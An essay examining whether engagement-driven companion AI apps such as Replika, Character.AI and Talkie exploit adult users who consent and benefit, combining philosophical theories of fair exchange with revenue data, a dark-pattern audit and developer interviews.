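# Can engagement-driven companion AI exploit users who consent and benefit?

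## Exploitation without harm, and why companion apps raise it

Companion AI is an AI character that people buy or use for an ongoing friendly, romantic or supportive relationship. Replika, Nomi and Character.AI are well-known examples, and Muldoon and Parke (2025) note in *Cruel companionship* that such services report millions of users worldwide. Many of these products are engagement-driven, meaning that the company designs or trains the character to increase the time, messages or return visits that earn it money. Critics often call this exploitation. The word easily applies when a company has deceived or hurt someone, but it is less clear that it can apply when the user understood the deal, agreed to it and benefited. Philosophers have long argued about such cases, mostly over sweatshops, paid surrogacy and price rises after disasters.

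Suppose a lonely adult pays 20 dollars a month for a companion app and talks to its character most evenings. She knows the character is software that a company runs to make money. The conversations make her feel better, and she would subscribe again. What complaint could she have against the company?

She is realistic. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a computational analysis of posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners, includes users who defend their choice as carefully considered. One compared it to choosing filet mignon over a gas station hot dog. Another still saw friends but thought that attachment to real people was not worth the risk of being hurt. Worry about emotional manipulation by companies appeared in 2.3% of posts. People who post in such a community are probably happier with their companions than people who tried one and left. The posts are therefore a poor guide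 to how common contented users are, but the question arises as long as some exist.

### What exploitation means

To exploit someone, in the sense used here, is to take unfair advantage of them for one's own gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) distinguishes this from the innocent sense in which a chess player exploits a weakness in an opponent's defence. The exploiter must also gain. A senior doctor who insults medical students abuses them, but a hospital that works its interns for long hours at low pay may be exploiting them, because it gains from their work.

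People disagree about what makes an advantage unfair, but they apply the word "exploitative" with some consistency. Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *What exploitation is*, asked about 550 professional philosophers and 1,500 members of the public to rate short scenarios about buying and selling mugs, from 0 (not at all exploitative) to 100. When both sides gained equally and neither had special power, the vast majority answered "not at all". Ratings rose when one side gained more or when one side had a monopoly, and when both were true, they rose by more than the sum of the two effects. The philosophers and the public largely agreed. This is good evidence of what people mean by "exploitative", but it can't show whether the sales they rated as exploitative are in fact wrong.

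Harmful exploitation, such as slavery, leaves the exploited party worse off than they would be with no deal. In mutually advantageous exploitation, the exploited party consents and ends up better off than with no deal. Wertheimer and Zwolinski (2001) point out in *Exploitation*, an earlier version of the same encyclopedia entry, that "mutual" refers to the advantage, and that only one side exploits the other.

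Whether a deal harms someone depends on its net effect on her. Someone who sells a book for 100 dollars loses the book, but nobody concludes that the sale harmed her. Likewise, the 20 dollars and the evenings that the subscriber gives up do not by themselves make her subscription harmful. If the comfort is worth more to her than everything she gives up for it, including whatever else she would have done with those evenings, she has gained.

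Consent needs a similar refinement. Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, distinguishes assent, or simply saying yes, from morally valid consent. A driver who hands over the car at gunpoint has assented, as has a patient who agrees to a procedure without proper information about the alternatives, but neither has given valid consent. Consent is valid, and so changes what the other party may do, only if the person has enough understanding and freedom. Valid consent separates borrowing from theft and a boxing match from an assault. The subscriber knows what she is buying and from whom, so her consent looks valid at first sight, but knowing the facts is only part of what validity requires.

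Philosophers also distinguish acts that are wrong in one respect, which they call *pro tanto* wrongs, from acts that are wrong overall. Breaking a promise to meet a friend is wrong in one respect, but it is still the right thing to do if keeping the promise would mean leaving an injured stranger by the road. So a critic could claim that the company wrongs the subscriber in one respect without claiming that it should never have sold her the app. A defender could admit that the terms are unfair but argue that her consent cancels the wrong.

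### The hiker and the water

In the standard example, a hiker lost in the desert meets someone who has a spare bottle of water and will sell it for 1,000 dollars. She buys it and survives.

Whether she gained or lost depends on the baseline, the situation with which we compare her position. She would have died without any sale, so she gained enormously compared with no deal. Compared with a hiker who bought the same bottle at a fair price, say 5 dollars, she is 995 dollars worse off. The two comparisons are consistent, and the charge of exploitation is based on the second.

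A companion app can gain at a user's expense even when the user also gains. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that neither side gains at the other's expense when both gain from a deal, but Wertheimer and Zwolinski disagree, and their reply seems right. Between the lowest price a seller would take and the highest a buyer would pay, each extra dollar for the seller is a dollar less for the buyer. In their example, a hardware store doubles the price of a snow shovel from 15 to 30 dollars when a blizzard hits. A customer who needs the shovel badly enough is glad to have it at 30 dollars, but she still pays the store 15 dollars more than she would have the day before.

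Economists define the surplus from a deal as what the good is worth to the buyer minus what it costs the seller to provide. The price determines how the buyer and seller divide that surplus. Suppose a companion app is worth 50 dollars a month to a subscriber and serving her costs the company 5, so the surplus is 45 dollars. At a price of 20 dollars, she gets 30 dollars of the surplus and the company gets 15. If the fair price were 12 dollars, the company would be taking 8 dollars a month that she should have kept, though she would still be much better off than without the app.

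This arithmetic doesn't determine the fair price. A deal isn't unfair just because one side takes most of the surplus. If the hiker values her life at a million dollars and the water costs the seller almost nothing, the surplus is about a million dollars, and she keeps 99.9% of it. If taking most of the surplus made a deal unfair, she would be exploiting the seller, which is absurd.

The buyer's desperation does not by itself make a sale exploitative either. Wertheimer and Zwolinski give the case of a surgeon who offers a life-saving operation for a reasonable fee. The patient has no real alternative, yet it would be odd to say the surgeon exploits her. If that is right, the subscriber does not have a complaint merely because she is lonely and a company makes money by relieving her loneliness.

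Calling any shortfall from a fair deal a harm would make all exploitation harmful by definition. We would still need to distinguish people who end up worse off than with no deal at all from people who are worse off only compared with a fair deal, and to explain what is wrong in the second case.

### Why harm is the easier case

When a deal leaves someone worse off, it is easy to explain why it is wrong. The harm may be enough, and there is often fraud or coercion as well. If a deal involves none of these, any wrong in it must be explained another way. In *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, Muñoz asks how it could be wrong to exploit "if the exploited party benefits". A companion app company was presumably free never to offer a subscriber anything, so it is hard to see how offering her something she is glad to have could be worse than offering nothing. Philosophers call this idea the nonworseness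 claim.

Much of the criticism of companion apps does not address this puzzle, because it concerns harm, deception or children. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) discusses the wrongful-death lawsuit that followed the suicide of a 14-year-old, and the limits that Character.AI then placed on users under 18. Baggot, writing from Catholic social teaching, worries about deception most when users are adolescent, isolated, bereaved or elderly. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Ong and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that AI companionship might benefit people substantially, and ask which of its traits do damage. These may well be the more urgent problems, but they do not include the case of a competent adult who has suffered no harm and believes nothing false about the product.

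Muldoon and Parke come closer, since they write about adults and say that companion products can exploit loneliness. They describe an "engagement-wellbeing paradox", in which developers can profit from prolonging the loneliness they offer to cure. They also grant that a company selling something users value shares its users' interests up to a point. They say these interests diverge when deeper attachment comes "at the cost of genuine wellbeing", which has not happened to a subscriber whose wellbeing has risen. But Muldoon and Parke also argue that an algorithm cannot meet anyone's genuine emotional needs. If that argument succeeds, she is wrong about her own gain, and the puzzle disappears because her case is one of harmful exploitation.

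*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of users' descriptions of commercial companions, accepts that the companies seek profit by providing a product users value, but holds that platforms can still exploit users' "relational labor", roughly the effort people put into keeping a relationship going. This is close to the subscriber's question, though the study treats such exploitation as a subtle form of manipulation, and it is worth distinguishing exploitation from manipulation.

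### Manipulation, coercion and fraud

Manipulation, coercion and fraud are all ways of getting a person's agreement. In Wertheimer and Zwolinski's account, coercion involves a threat to make someone worse off than some baseline if she refuses. A man coerces a shopkeeper if he threatens to bomb her shop unless she pays him 100 dollars a week, but not if he offers to clean it every night for the same money. Fraud uses false information, as when a car dealer winds an odometer back from 90,000 miles to 50,000. Manipulation is harder to define, but roughly, it steers a choice by playing on feelings or weaknesses in a way that gets around the person's own judgement.

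A companion company would coerce a subscriber if it threatened to publish her conversations unless she renewed. It would defraud her if it told her that a human was typing the replies. It would arguably manipulate her if it designed the character to beg her to stay whenever she tried to cancel.

Each of these often helps bring about exploitation, since a deceived or frightened buyer will accept worse terms. But someone who tricks a friend into seeing a doctor manipulates the friend without exploiting them. And the customer in the blizzard can be exploited even though she knows what a shovel is and what it cost yesterday, and no one has threatened her. Zwolinski (2018), in *Exploitation and Consent*, concludes that defects in consent are neither necessary nor sufficient for exploitation, though they may affect how serious it is. *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* likewise denies that rules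 against harm or coercion fully explain the wrong of exploitation. It argues that its deepest source is the extraction of excessive benefits from people who cannot reasonably refuse.

The hiker is an imperfect example here. Ferguson argues that anyone who meets a person dying of thirst plausibly has a duty to help, so threatening to walk away unless she pays is threatening to do something impermissible, and is therefore coercive. Companion companies have no obvious duty to provide anyone with a companion, so in that respect the subscriber is more like the customer buying a shovel than the hiker.

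### Who the exploiter would be

If anyone exploits the subscriber, it is the company that runs the AI character and receives her subscription money, even if the character writes that it missed her. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, describes a three-party arrangement in which the provider determines how the AI responds to the user and can alter or end it at will. Neither this description nor the charge of exploitation depends on a claim about what the AI is. Whether a company could exploit the AI itself is a separate question, which *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses using an imagined humanlike being whose labour others sell without paying her.

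The charge of exploitation also doesn't require that the company made the subscriber lonely. Muldoon and Parke trace loneliness partly to the decline of public services and community life. This decline may make people vulnerable, but the company earns money from that vulnerability.

There are four main answers to the subscriber's question. One is that the company wrongs her if the terms are unfair, for instance if the price is too high. A second is that it wrongs her by profiting from an unmet need, and a third is that it wrongs her by holding power over her. The fourth is that the sale is permissible if her consent is valid and she really benefits. Much depends on whether users gain, and compared with what; on whether consent stays valid under emotional pressure; and on whether it matters who made the user dependent.

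## How companion apps earn money from attachment

The subscriber in the example pays one flat fee, and the company sells her nothing else. Popular companion apps usually let people start for free and then earn money from them in several ways, some of which depend on attachment much more than others.

### What companies sell

A subscription often buys a better version of a character the user already talks to. Character.AI lets people chat with characters that other users have created. In April 2026 its c.ai+ subscription cost $9.99 a month or $94.99 a year and came with better memory, newer models, unlimited voice calls and no ads, according to Wyse's *Character.AI pricing, features, company info, and alternatives* (2026). Replika gives each user a single customisable companion. It charges for voice calls, roleplay and relationship modes, according to Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription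 Revenue*. Someone who wants a romantic partner rather than a friend may therefore have to pay for one.

Memory is worth more in a companion than in most software because people expect a friend to remember their lives. Attached users may also pay to keep a particular model. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, recounts that users attached to GPT-4o protested when OpenAI replaced it in August 2025, and that the company restored it for those who paid.

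Many apps also have their own currency, which users buy with real money or earn by using the app. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) found such currencies in all five apps they audited. Users spend them on things like AI-generated images, or clothes and furniture for the character. Prices in an invented currency make it harder for users to see how much real money they are spending, and leftover credit gives them a reason to come back. Character.AI calls its currency Charms. According to eesel AI's *Character AI pricing in 2026*, users earn Charms through activity and spend them on images or on "swipes", which replace a character's reply with a new one. Subscribers get unlimited swipes without spending Charms.

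Some apps assign levels to a user's relationship with a character. Paradot users raise their level by collecting "relationship points". Replika and Linky also have levels, and on all three apps a higher level can unlock features such as greater "intimacy".

Companion apps earn advertising money from many of the users who don't pay. In February 2026, a reviewer on Google Play's *Character AI* page complained that ads had started interrupting chats and could be removed only with money or Charms. The company replied that millions of daily chats are expensive to run and that ads help keep the app free. Users can recognise these interruptions as ads. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, is more worried about undisclosed promotion inside the character's own messages, which a user could mistake for friendly recommendations. Figueroa wants the law to prohibit such promotion,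 including in apps that users already pay for.

Conversations also give companies personal data. Rauh and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Linky and Nomi allowed the companies to use data for "any purpose", and that the apps' policies left it unclear whether companies could train models on users' conversations. The value of this data is hard to estimate. MiniMax, the Chinese company that owns the companion app Talkie, doesn't list data sales in its revenue breakdown, but it describes user feedback as valuable for improving its products, so the data seems to earn the company money indirectly.

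### Users, payers and revenue

The best public figures come from MiniMax's listing document, prepared before its shares began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026. It covers Talkie together with Xingye, the version for mainland China. Sacra's *Character.AI*, an outside estimate, puts that app's revenue at a rate of $30 million a year in July 2025, with about 20 million monthly users. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) provides figures for Seewa AI, a much smaller site run by one man in Paris.

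| Product and period | Users | Payers | Price or spending | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie and Xingye, January to September 2025 | 20.1 million a month on average | 1.39 million over nine months | about $5 per payer over nine months | $18.75 million over nine months |
| Character.AI, 2025–26 | about 20 million a month | roughly 250,000 to 320,000, inferred from price and revenue | $9.99 a month or $94.99 a year | about $30 million a year |
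| Seewa AI, spring 2026 | nearly 400 | about 8 at most, inferred from price and revenue | $12.49 or $24.99 a month | about $100 a month |

Two of the three counts of payers are rough estimates. The Character.AI count assumes that all the company's revenue comes from subscriptions, but it also sells ads, so the true number may be lower. The Talkie count is rough because MiniMax's summary gives average spending instead of the subscription price.

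Few users pay. The number of people who paid for Talkie during the nine months was about 7% of its average monthly users. MiniMax counts anyone who paid even once, so the share paying in any one month was probably smaller. Advertising brought in $11.2 million of Talkie's revenue, subscriptions $6.6 million and purchases of credit about $1 million. Advertising's share of revenue fell from three-quarters in 2024 to 60% in this period as subscriptions grew.

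The subscriber in the example would have spent $180 in those nine months, compared with about $5 for the average Talkie payer. Her spending is unusually high, but Figueroa cites a press report about a married man who spent $10,000 on purchases for his virtual girlfriend.

MiniMax's profits on these products are also small. The company reports that its consumer products together brought in $38.0 million in the nine months and cost $36.2 million to provide, mostly for computing, before any spending on research or marketing. The total includes Hailuo AI, a video generator that may be more expensive to run than a chat app, so Talkie's own margin could be quite different. Outsiders can't tell whether most companion products are overpriced because they don't know what the products cost to provide.

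More recent results don't report Talkie's revenue separately. Revenue from all of MiniMax's consumer products rose to $53.1 million in 2025, and the company's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to higher user engagement and greater willingness to pay. In the first half of 2026, revenue from these products was $42.6 million, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

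Estimates of the whole market are much less reliable. Claypool cites the analytics firm Appfigures, which counted 337 companion apps that earn revenue and projected that they would earn more than $120 million worldwide in 2025. The Bureau cites an estimate by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that the UK sector alone earned about £1.3 billion in 2024. The UK figure is more than ten times the worldwide one, so the two estimates must be counting different things.

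### An audit of five apps

The audit by Rauh and colleagues, published in May 2026, is the most detailed source on what users see, which financial accounts barely cover. The team, based mainly at Trinity College Dublin, narrowed a list of more than 130 apps to those that focus on simulating relationships and let users customise a character. They then picked the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

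One researcher followed a three-stage script through each app. The researcher first signed up and created a character, then tried everything available without payment. In the third stage, the researcher bought some currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and followed the steps to cancel. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived. The whole team annotated the recordings of the first stage, and then two members independently annotated those of the second and third.

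They were looking above all for "dark patterns", which they define as interface designs that benefit the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, whether or not anyone intended this. They recorded 276:

- 87 involved missing, delayed, unclear or false information, often about what a subscription includes.
- 100 involved skewed or restricted choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X" to decline.
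- 89 fitted neither description, and many of these were pop-up ads.

The totals for each app ranged only from 50 in Nomi to 63 in Replika. The team also recorded 171 cases of human-like presentation, 55 of stereotyped or erotic content and 65 of technical faults. These figures add up to 567, although the paper gives a total of 575. Human-like presentation varied much more between apps, from 18 cases in Linky to 58 in Paradot. Most often it suggested that the character had its own feelings or desires.

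Some of the features that matter most for income appeared in every app, and others in only one or two:

| Feature | Apps |
|---|---|
| In-app currency | all five |
| Asking for payment only after the user has started to use a feature | all five |
| Nudges to return regularly | all five |
| Free currency for opening the app each day | Replika, Linky, Paradot |
| Relationship levels | Replika, Linky, Paradot |
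| Free currency for turning on notifications | Linky, Paradot |
| Free currency for inviting friends | Paradot, HiWaifu |
| Paid draws for random cards | Linky |

The audit also found emotional upselling, which means using the character's expressed feelings, or the user's feelings, to sell the user something more. Replika places the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion reacts happily when the user buys something for it. Paradot told the researcher that it was creating memories, but anyone who clicked to see them saw an offer to upgrade first.

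The annotators sometimes disagreed about what counted as a dark pattern, including in 12% of the 89 cases that fitted neither main category, twice the average rate. In one disputed case, a character thanked the user for a purchase. A companion's thanks may mean more to someone who is attached to it than a shop assistant's thanks, which few people would object to.

The audit covers only a new user's first encounters with each app in November 2025, so it can't show what happens after months of attachment, when emotional sales pitches might work best. The test account belonged to a man seeking a female character and mostly used default settings. The count of dark patterns doesn't measure how often a typical user meets them. The most important limit is that the audit examined the apps and not their users, so it couldn't measure how many people bought something because of a design or regretted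 buying it.

They compared their findings with Google Play reviews, searching nearly 14,000 for comments on each kind of feature. Human-like design came up more often in relevant positive reviews than in negative ones, an average of 5.5 against 3.2 per app. The samples were tiny, but they suggest some users value the features that make a companion easier to sell.

### What small developers told the Bureau

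For its June 2026 inquiry, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reviewed dozens of companion and roleplay platforms. It also interviewed four people who had built their own, so it could ask about the reasons for design choices, which an auditor has to guess.

Noé Campo built Seewa AI in three weeks. He allows users ten free messages a day and told the Bureau that "the game is to restrict as much free usage as possible". Users can design a character's appearance for free, but they have to pay when they click "create". If someone stays away for several days, an automated system emails them a message based on their last conversation. Campo's example was "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

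Dennis Colley, who runs HereHaven from Canada, offers unlimited free messages but charges for longer replies, more personas and multiple chats with the same character. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a roleplay app in Romania with his wife, said that a developer interested only in money would drop all the safety guardrails. Minh Luong built OpenCharacter in London and has since sold it. He said that it has 100,000 users, who spent an average of about 30 minutes a day on it, and that the top 1% spent three to four hours. Luong also said that the incentives all favoured designing apps to take up more of people's time, and that he had become uncomfortable with the industry.

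Campo and Luong could also read their users' conversations. Seewa AI falsely told users that their chats were encrypted and would stay between them and their companion. About a third of the photos users uploaded carried the site's "intimate" tag. People who relied on those assurances were deceived, so their case differs from that of a subscriber who understands the terms. The Bureau also found weak age checks across the market and reported that some platforms were trying to attract young users with characters built around incest or self-harm.

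Accounts from four small developers who agreed to be interviewed may not apply to Replika or MiniMax, and most of their figures are self-reported. But the developers explained the purpose of some of their designs, which an audit cannot establish. Campo's email sounds affectionate by design, and he built a system to send it to people who have stopped replying.

### What each way of charging rewards

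Companies pay to generate every reply. Character.AI handles more than a billion queries a day, and its costs rise with use, according to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*. Heavy use therefore benefits a company only if it brings in more money than it costs.

Whether a company makes more money from heavier users depends on how it charges. Suppose each reply costs the company half a cent. A user who receives 1,000 replies a month then costs it $5, and one who receives 3,000 costs it $15. If both pay a flat $20 a month, the company makes $15 from the lighter user and $5 from the heavier one. If it charges two cents a reply instead, it makes $15 and $45. If the app is free and ads bring in 0.8 cents a reply, it makes $3 and $9.

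On these numbers, a company that charges a flat fee earns the most from people who chat a little, enjoy it and keep paying. That gives it a reason to keep users satisfied without taking up much of their time. But first it has to persuade people to subscribe. According to Sacra, Character.AI turns its heaviest free users into subscribers, so a company with a flat fee may still want free users to become absorbed.

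The company also needs subscribers to renew. Some renew because they like the product, but others may renew because of lock-in, which means leaving gets harder as the companion's memory and their shared history grow, since neither can be taken elsewhere. Both groups pay the same fee, so no one can tell from the company's revenue why its subscribers renew.

Advertising ties revenue to use more directly. MiniMax earns ad revenue when users view or click on an ad, and it expects this income to keep contributing as engagement grows. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video ad every time a user opens a chat, so ten short visits produce more ad views than one long one. An app that charges per message earns more from the long visit, but under both models the company gains from extra use whether or not the user is better off.

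A company that sells gifts or extra messages inside the chat has a reason to offer them when the user most wants them, perhaps after a tender exchange or just as the free messages run out. One emotional evening could bring in more money than a month of small talk, so time spent on an app is a poor guide to how much pressure its users are under to buy.

Free users who see no ads bring in no revenue until they pay, which helps explain Campo's limit of ten messages. Most large apps mix these revenue models, so their incentives are mixed. Talkie gets most of its revenue from ads and a growing share from subscriptions, and a user who comes back every day can increase both. Designed dependency is reliance that a product's design foreseeably creates and that the company earns money from. An incentive to create this dependency doesn't prove that a company has done so, for example by training its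 model to hold users' attention.

The practices that matter for the moral argument are these:

1. Flat subscription: the company charges a fixed fee for a month or a year of access.
2. Paid memory and models: the company charges for a character that remembers more or replies better.
3. Locked intimacy: the company charges for romantic or sexual content, or for a change in the kind of relationship.
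4. Virtual currency and gifts: users buy or earn credit and spend it on extra content or on things for the character.
5. Affection levels and daily rewards: the app scores the relationship or gives users something for returning each day.
6. Advertising: the company shows ads around the conversation, or places promotions within it.
7. Data use: the company uses what people tell their companions to improve its products or for other commercial purposes.
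8. Emotional upselling: the company uses the character's expressed feelings, or the user's, to sell a further purchase.
9. Appeals to return or stay: the app sends messages in the character's voice when a user has been away or is about to leave.

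## The view that the wrong lies in unfair terms

Many philosophers think exploitation is wrong because the gains are shared unfairly. On this view, a company can exploit a user even if she gains from her subscription, by keeping more of the gains than it should. Ferguson names Alan Wertheimer, John Roemer, Hillel Steiner and Richard Arneson among these philosophers, and thinks Robert Goodin and Mikhail Valdman belong with them. They disagree about what makes a share unfair. The disagreement matters a lot for companion apps, because attachment can raise what an app is worth to a user without changing what it costs to provide.

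Suppose a new user would pay at most 50 dollars a month for her companion. The company charges her 20 dollars and spends 4 to serve her. Six months later she is attached to the character and would pay up to 200 dollars a month to keep it. The company notices this and raises her price to 60.

| | First month | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Most she would pay | $50 | $200 |
| Cost of serving her | $4 | $4 |
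| Price | $20 | $60 |
| Her gain | $30 | $140 |
| Company's gain | $16 | $56 |
| Price that would split the gains equally | $27 | $102 |

The new price looks like a clear case of taking advantage. The company does nothing more for her than it did in the first month, and it can charge more only because leaving would now hurt. An account of fair terms should either explain what is wrong with charging her 60 dollars or give a good reason to think that nothing is.

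### Equal division

The simplest proposal is to give each side half the surplus. In the first month the surplus is 46 dollars, so each side should get 23 and the price should be 27. After six months the surplus is 196 dollars, so each side should get 98 and the price should be 102.

If exploiting someone meant taking more than half of the surplus, the user would be exploiting the company in both cases. She would be exploiting it more after the price she pays triples, because her share rises from 65% to 71%.

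This is the same absurd result as in the hiker case, but without the life-or-death stakes that might make that case seem special. As the user grows more attached, equal division allows the price to rise by 50 cents for every extra dollar she would pay. Some of what she would pay may reflect dread of losing the companion rather than enjoyment of it, yet the company could claim half of that too. To charge fair prices on this view, a company would have to find out how attached each user was and charge the most attached users the most.

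A defender could reply that the company helped to create the extra value and so deserves part of it. But that replaces equal shares with shares based on contribution, which are very hard to calculate. *The Paradox of Exploitation* (Ferguson, 2013) reports that Wertheimer gave up on contribution as a standard for this reason. The companion became worth 200 dollars through conversations that needed both the user's confidences and the company's model, and there is no obvious way to say how much of the increase each produced.

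The equal-division standard also makes too many transactions unfair. Ferguson (2020), in *Are we all exploiters?*, gives the example of a return bus ticket that costs 5 dollars every day. The trip's value to a passenger changes with the weather and the day's plans, so the price that would split the gains equally changes too. By this standard, almost every ticket is unfair, sometimes to the passenger and sometimes to the bus company, and usually nobody can tell which. Ferguson responds by adding a condition about what the exploiter believes. But the example is also a reason to doubt that fairness depends on how much each buyer happens to want the good.

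### What rational bargainers would accept

A more sophisticated proposal starts from what two rational people would agree to. The mathematician John Nash gave the best-known answer in 1950. Call the most the user would pay *v*, the cost of serving her *c* and the price *p*. If there is no deal, both sides gain nothing. If there is a deal, she gains *v* − *p* and the company gains *p* − *c*. The Nash solution is the price that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible:

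(*v* − *p*) × (*p* − *c*)

The two gains always add to *v* − *c*, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The solution is therefore *p* = (*v* + *c*) / 2, which again gives 27 dollars and then 102.

Nash's formula gives the same result as equal division here only because the example measures gains in dollars. Nash measured them in utility, roughly how well an outcome satisfies each side's preferences, and by that measure someone who badly wants to secure at least a small gain ends up with worse terms. Suppose the first few dollars matter more to the user than later ones, as they might if she is short of money. If her utility rises with the square root of her gain, the Nash solution gives her only a third of the surplus, and her price after six months should be about 135 dollars.

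Nash showed that only his solution meets four conditions: it wastes no possible gains, it doesn't depend on the units in which we measure utility, it treats identically placed bargainers alike, and it doesn't change when we remove options that nobody would have chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another defence, by the political philosopher Brian Barry. Each side would reject an arbitrator if it expected to get more by bargaining directly, so an arbitrator acceptable to both must come close to the Nash solution. This is a good reason to expect bargainers to settle there, but it doesn't show that the outcome is fair, because a powerful bargainer would reject a fair arbitrator for the same reason.

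A further objection is that the Nash solution takes as given what each side would have without a deal. In the encyclopedia's example, a thief burgles a traveller's hotel room and she has to sell her phone quickly. With more time she might get $1,000, but she needs the money now and would take $100. The only buyer she can find would pay up to $200, so the Nash solution is $150. The burglary lowered that price, and the formula cannot correct for it.

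The starting point makes an even bigger difference to the companion user. The price of 102 dollars was calculated as if she would have no companion without a deal. Suppose a rival sells an equivalent new companion for 8 dollars a month, and it would be worth 50 dollars to her, as her own was at first. She could gain 42 dollars by switching, so the most she would pay to stay is 158 dollars, and the Nash price falls to 81. If she could also take her shared history to the rival, making the companion there worth the full 200 dollars to her, she would pay at most 8 dollars to stay, and the Nash price would be 6. She is equally fond of her companion in all three cases, and the company's costs are the same.

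A defender of bargaining solutions can reply that we should calculate them from a fair starting point. *Trade, Exploitation, and the Problem of Unequal Opportunity Costs* (2021) considers a similar repair to a related theory, which judges trades by whether each side's benefits match its costs. If those costs include the opportunities each side gives up, the side with better alternatives deserves a larger share, which seems wrong. If the costs exclude those opportunities, the theory has other awkward results. One possible fix is to imagine that both sides have equally good alternatives. Something like this would help the companion user, but most of the moral argument would then be about which starting point is fair, with the formula only working out the consequences of that choice.

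### The price in a competitive market

By Wertheimer's standard, the fair price is the one that informed and unpressured buyers and sellers would reach in a competitive market, so it does not depend on how much the good is worth to a particular buyer. He meant the standard only for cases in which the seller has no duty to provide the good and there is room to bargain over the price. He thought that such a price might still be unjust, all things considered, even if neither side was exploiting the other.

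The role of competition is clearest in Wertheimer's case of a motorist stuck in a snowstorm, as retold in Richard's *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*. The motorist would pay up to 100 denarii for a tow, and a passing driver would do it for 50. If she is the only driver there, she can hold out for 100. If a second driver stops who would also do it for 50, the price falls to 50, because the motorist can choose the cheaper offer. He is just as desperate, but his desperation no longer affects the price. On Wertheimer's view, a lone driver should charge what she could have charged if she had a competitor.

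This view explains the hiker's complaint about the 1,000-dollar bottle of water without implying that she exploits the seller. It also explains why the surgeon who charges a normal fee does nothing wrong.

The rival's price is the natural benchmark for the companion's price. If a well-informed newcomer can get an equivalent companion for 8 dollars, the original price of 20 dollars was already 12 dollars too high. After six months, the user pays 52 dollars more than the rival charges. The company might defend the difference as a fair return on a unique good, since the rival can't supply a companion that shares her history.

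Sellers of unique goods can sometimes charge more than a competitive price without acting unfairly. Ferguson imagines a village butcher who spends months learning to bake and becomes the only person there selling rolls. His rolls cost more than they would if the other butchers sold them too, but that seems a fair reward for his work. Similarly, Wertheimer thinks a ski resort can fairly charge more at weekends, because it has to build enough lifts for its busiest days, and an airport taxi driver can fairly charge for time spent waiting.

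The 52 dollars are harder to defend in this way. The baker's customers pay more because he makes something the other butchers can't yet. We assumed that the two companions are equivalent when new, so the company's product is no better than its rival's. If newcomers who knew both products would pay 7 dollars more for this one, the company could fairly charge 15, but the rest of the difference would still come from the history. The user wrote about half of that history herself, and she has already paid for the company's half, month by month. The baker's advantage will probably shrink as other butchers learn to bake, but the company's grows with every conversation, and the rival can't reduce it while the company keeps the history to itself.

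The encyclopedia's example of a child's school artwork is a better comparison. The artwork is one of a kind, but its market price is close to zero because only the parents want it. Suppose the school kept the picture and asked the parents for 500 dollars. They might pay and even be glad to have it at that price. But the price would reflect how much they love their child, and the school could charge it only because it was holding the picture. A record of someone's conversations with a companion is also irreplaceable to her and worth little to most other people.

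The company could also argue that businesses often sell something cheaply at first and make their money later, as printer makers do with ink. If the user knew from the start that the price would rise, perhaps we should judge the whole deal. But a year with the rival costs 96 dollars, and six months at the company's higher price of 60 dollars a month already cost 360. To match the rival's price over the year, the company would have had to pay her 44 dollars a month for the first six months. It charged her 20. So the 52 dollars a month above the rival's price are almost entirely a charge for lock-in, unless users with a long history cost more to serve, which they don't in this example.

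### Locke's anchor and personalised prices

In "Venditio", a short text from 1695, John Locke considered whether a seller may charge a buyer more because the buyer is in distress. In his example, two ships meet at sea. One has lost all its anchors in a storm, and the other has a spare. A ship without an anchor can't safely approach the coast or ride out bad weather, so its captain would pay almost anything. Locke thought the seller could charge only what he would have charged a buyer who was not in distress.

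Yet Locke saw nothing wrong with a merchant who sells corn for 20 shillings a bushel in Dunkirk, where people are close to famine, while it sells for 5 shillings in Ostend, twenty miles away. The merchant charges everyone in Dunkirk the same price, which reflects a shortage across the town. If he charged less, speculators could buy his corn and resell it at the full price. And if merchants couldn't earn high prices in some ports to cover their losses in others, they would stop sending corn. None of this applies to the anchor, whose price would depend only on one captain's bad luck.

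Scholars disagree about what Locke considered a just price for the anchor. The Stanford entry takes him to mean the going rate, so that if anchors normally sell for 100 pounds, charging a desperate captain 5,000 is unjust. Guzmán and Munger (2013), in *Euvoluntariness and just market exchange*, read him as meaning the anchor's value to the seller, including the risk he takes by sailing on without a spare. They base this partly on another of Locke's cases, adding their own numbers. A man values his horse at 40 pounds because he is fond of it, though similar horses sell for 20 at the nearest market. A stranger who urgently needs a horse would pay 70. On their reading, the just price is 40, so the owner can charge for his own attachment but not for the stranger's need.

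On either reading, 60 dollars is too much for the companion. The going rate is the 20 dollars the company charges newcomers. The companion is worth only about 4 dollars to the company, because the company isn't fond of the character and can serve this user without turning anyone else away. A limit of 4 dollars would leave the company with no profit, which seems too strict when the user faces heartache rather than shipwreck. Guzmán and Munger themselves doubt that a seller must always give up the whole gain. They suggest that the highest just price falls as the buyer becomes more desperate, until it reaches the seller's valuation.

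They also describe a practical test, in which the seller imagines negotiating with the same buyer if she were not in distress. A companion company can easily apply this test because it deals every day with users who aren't attached to their companions. It can ask what it would charge an attached user if she had signed up this morning.

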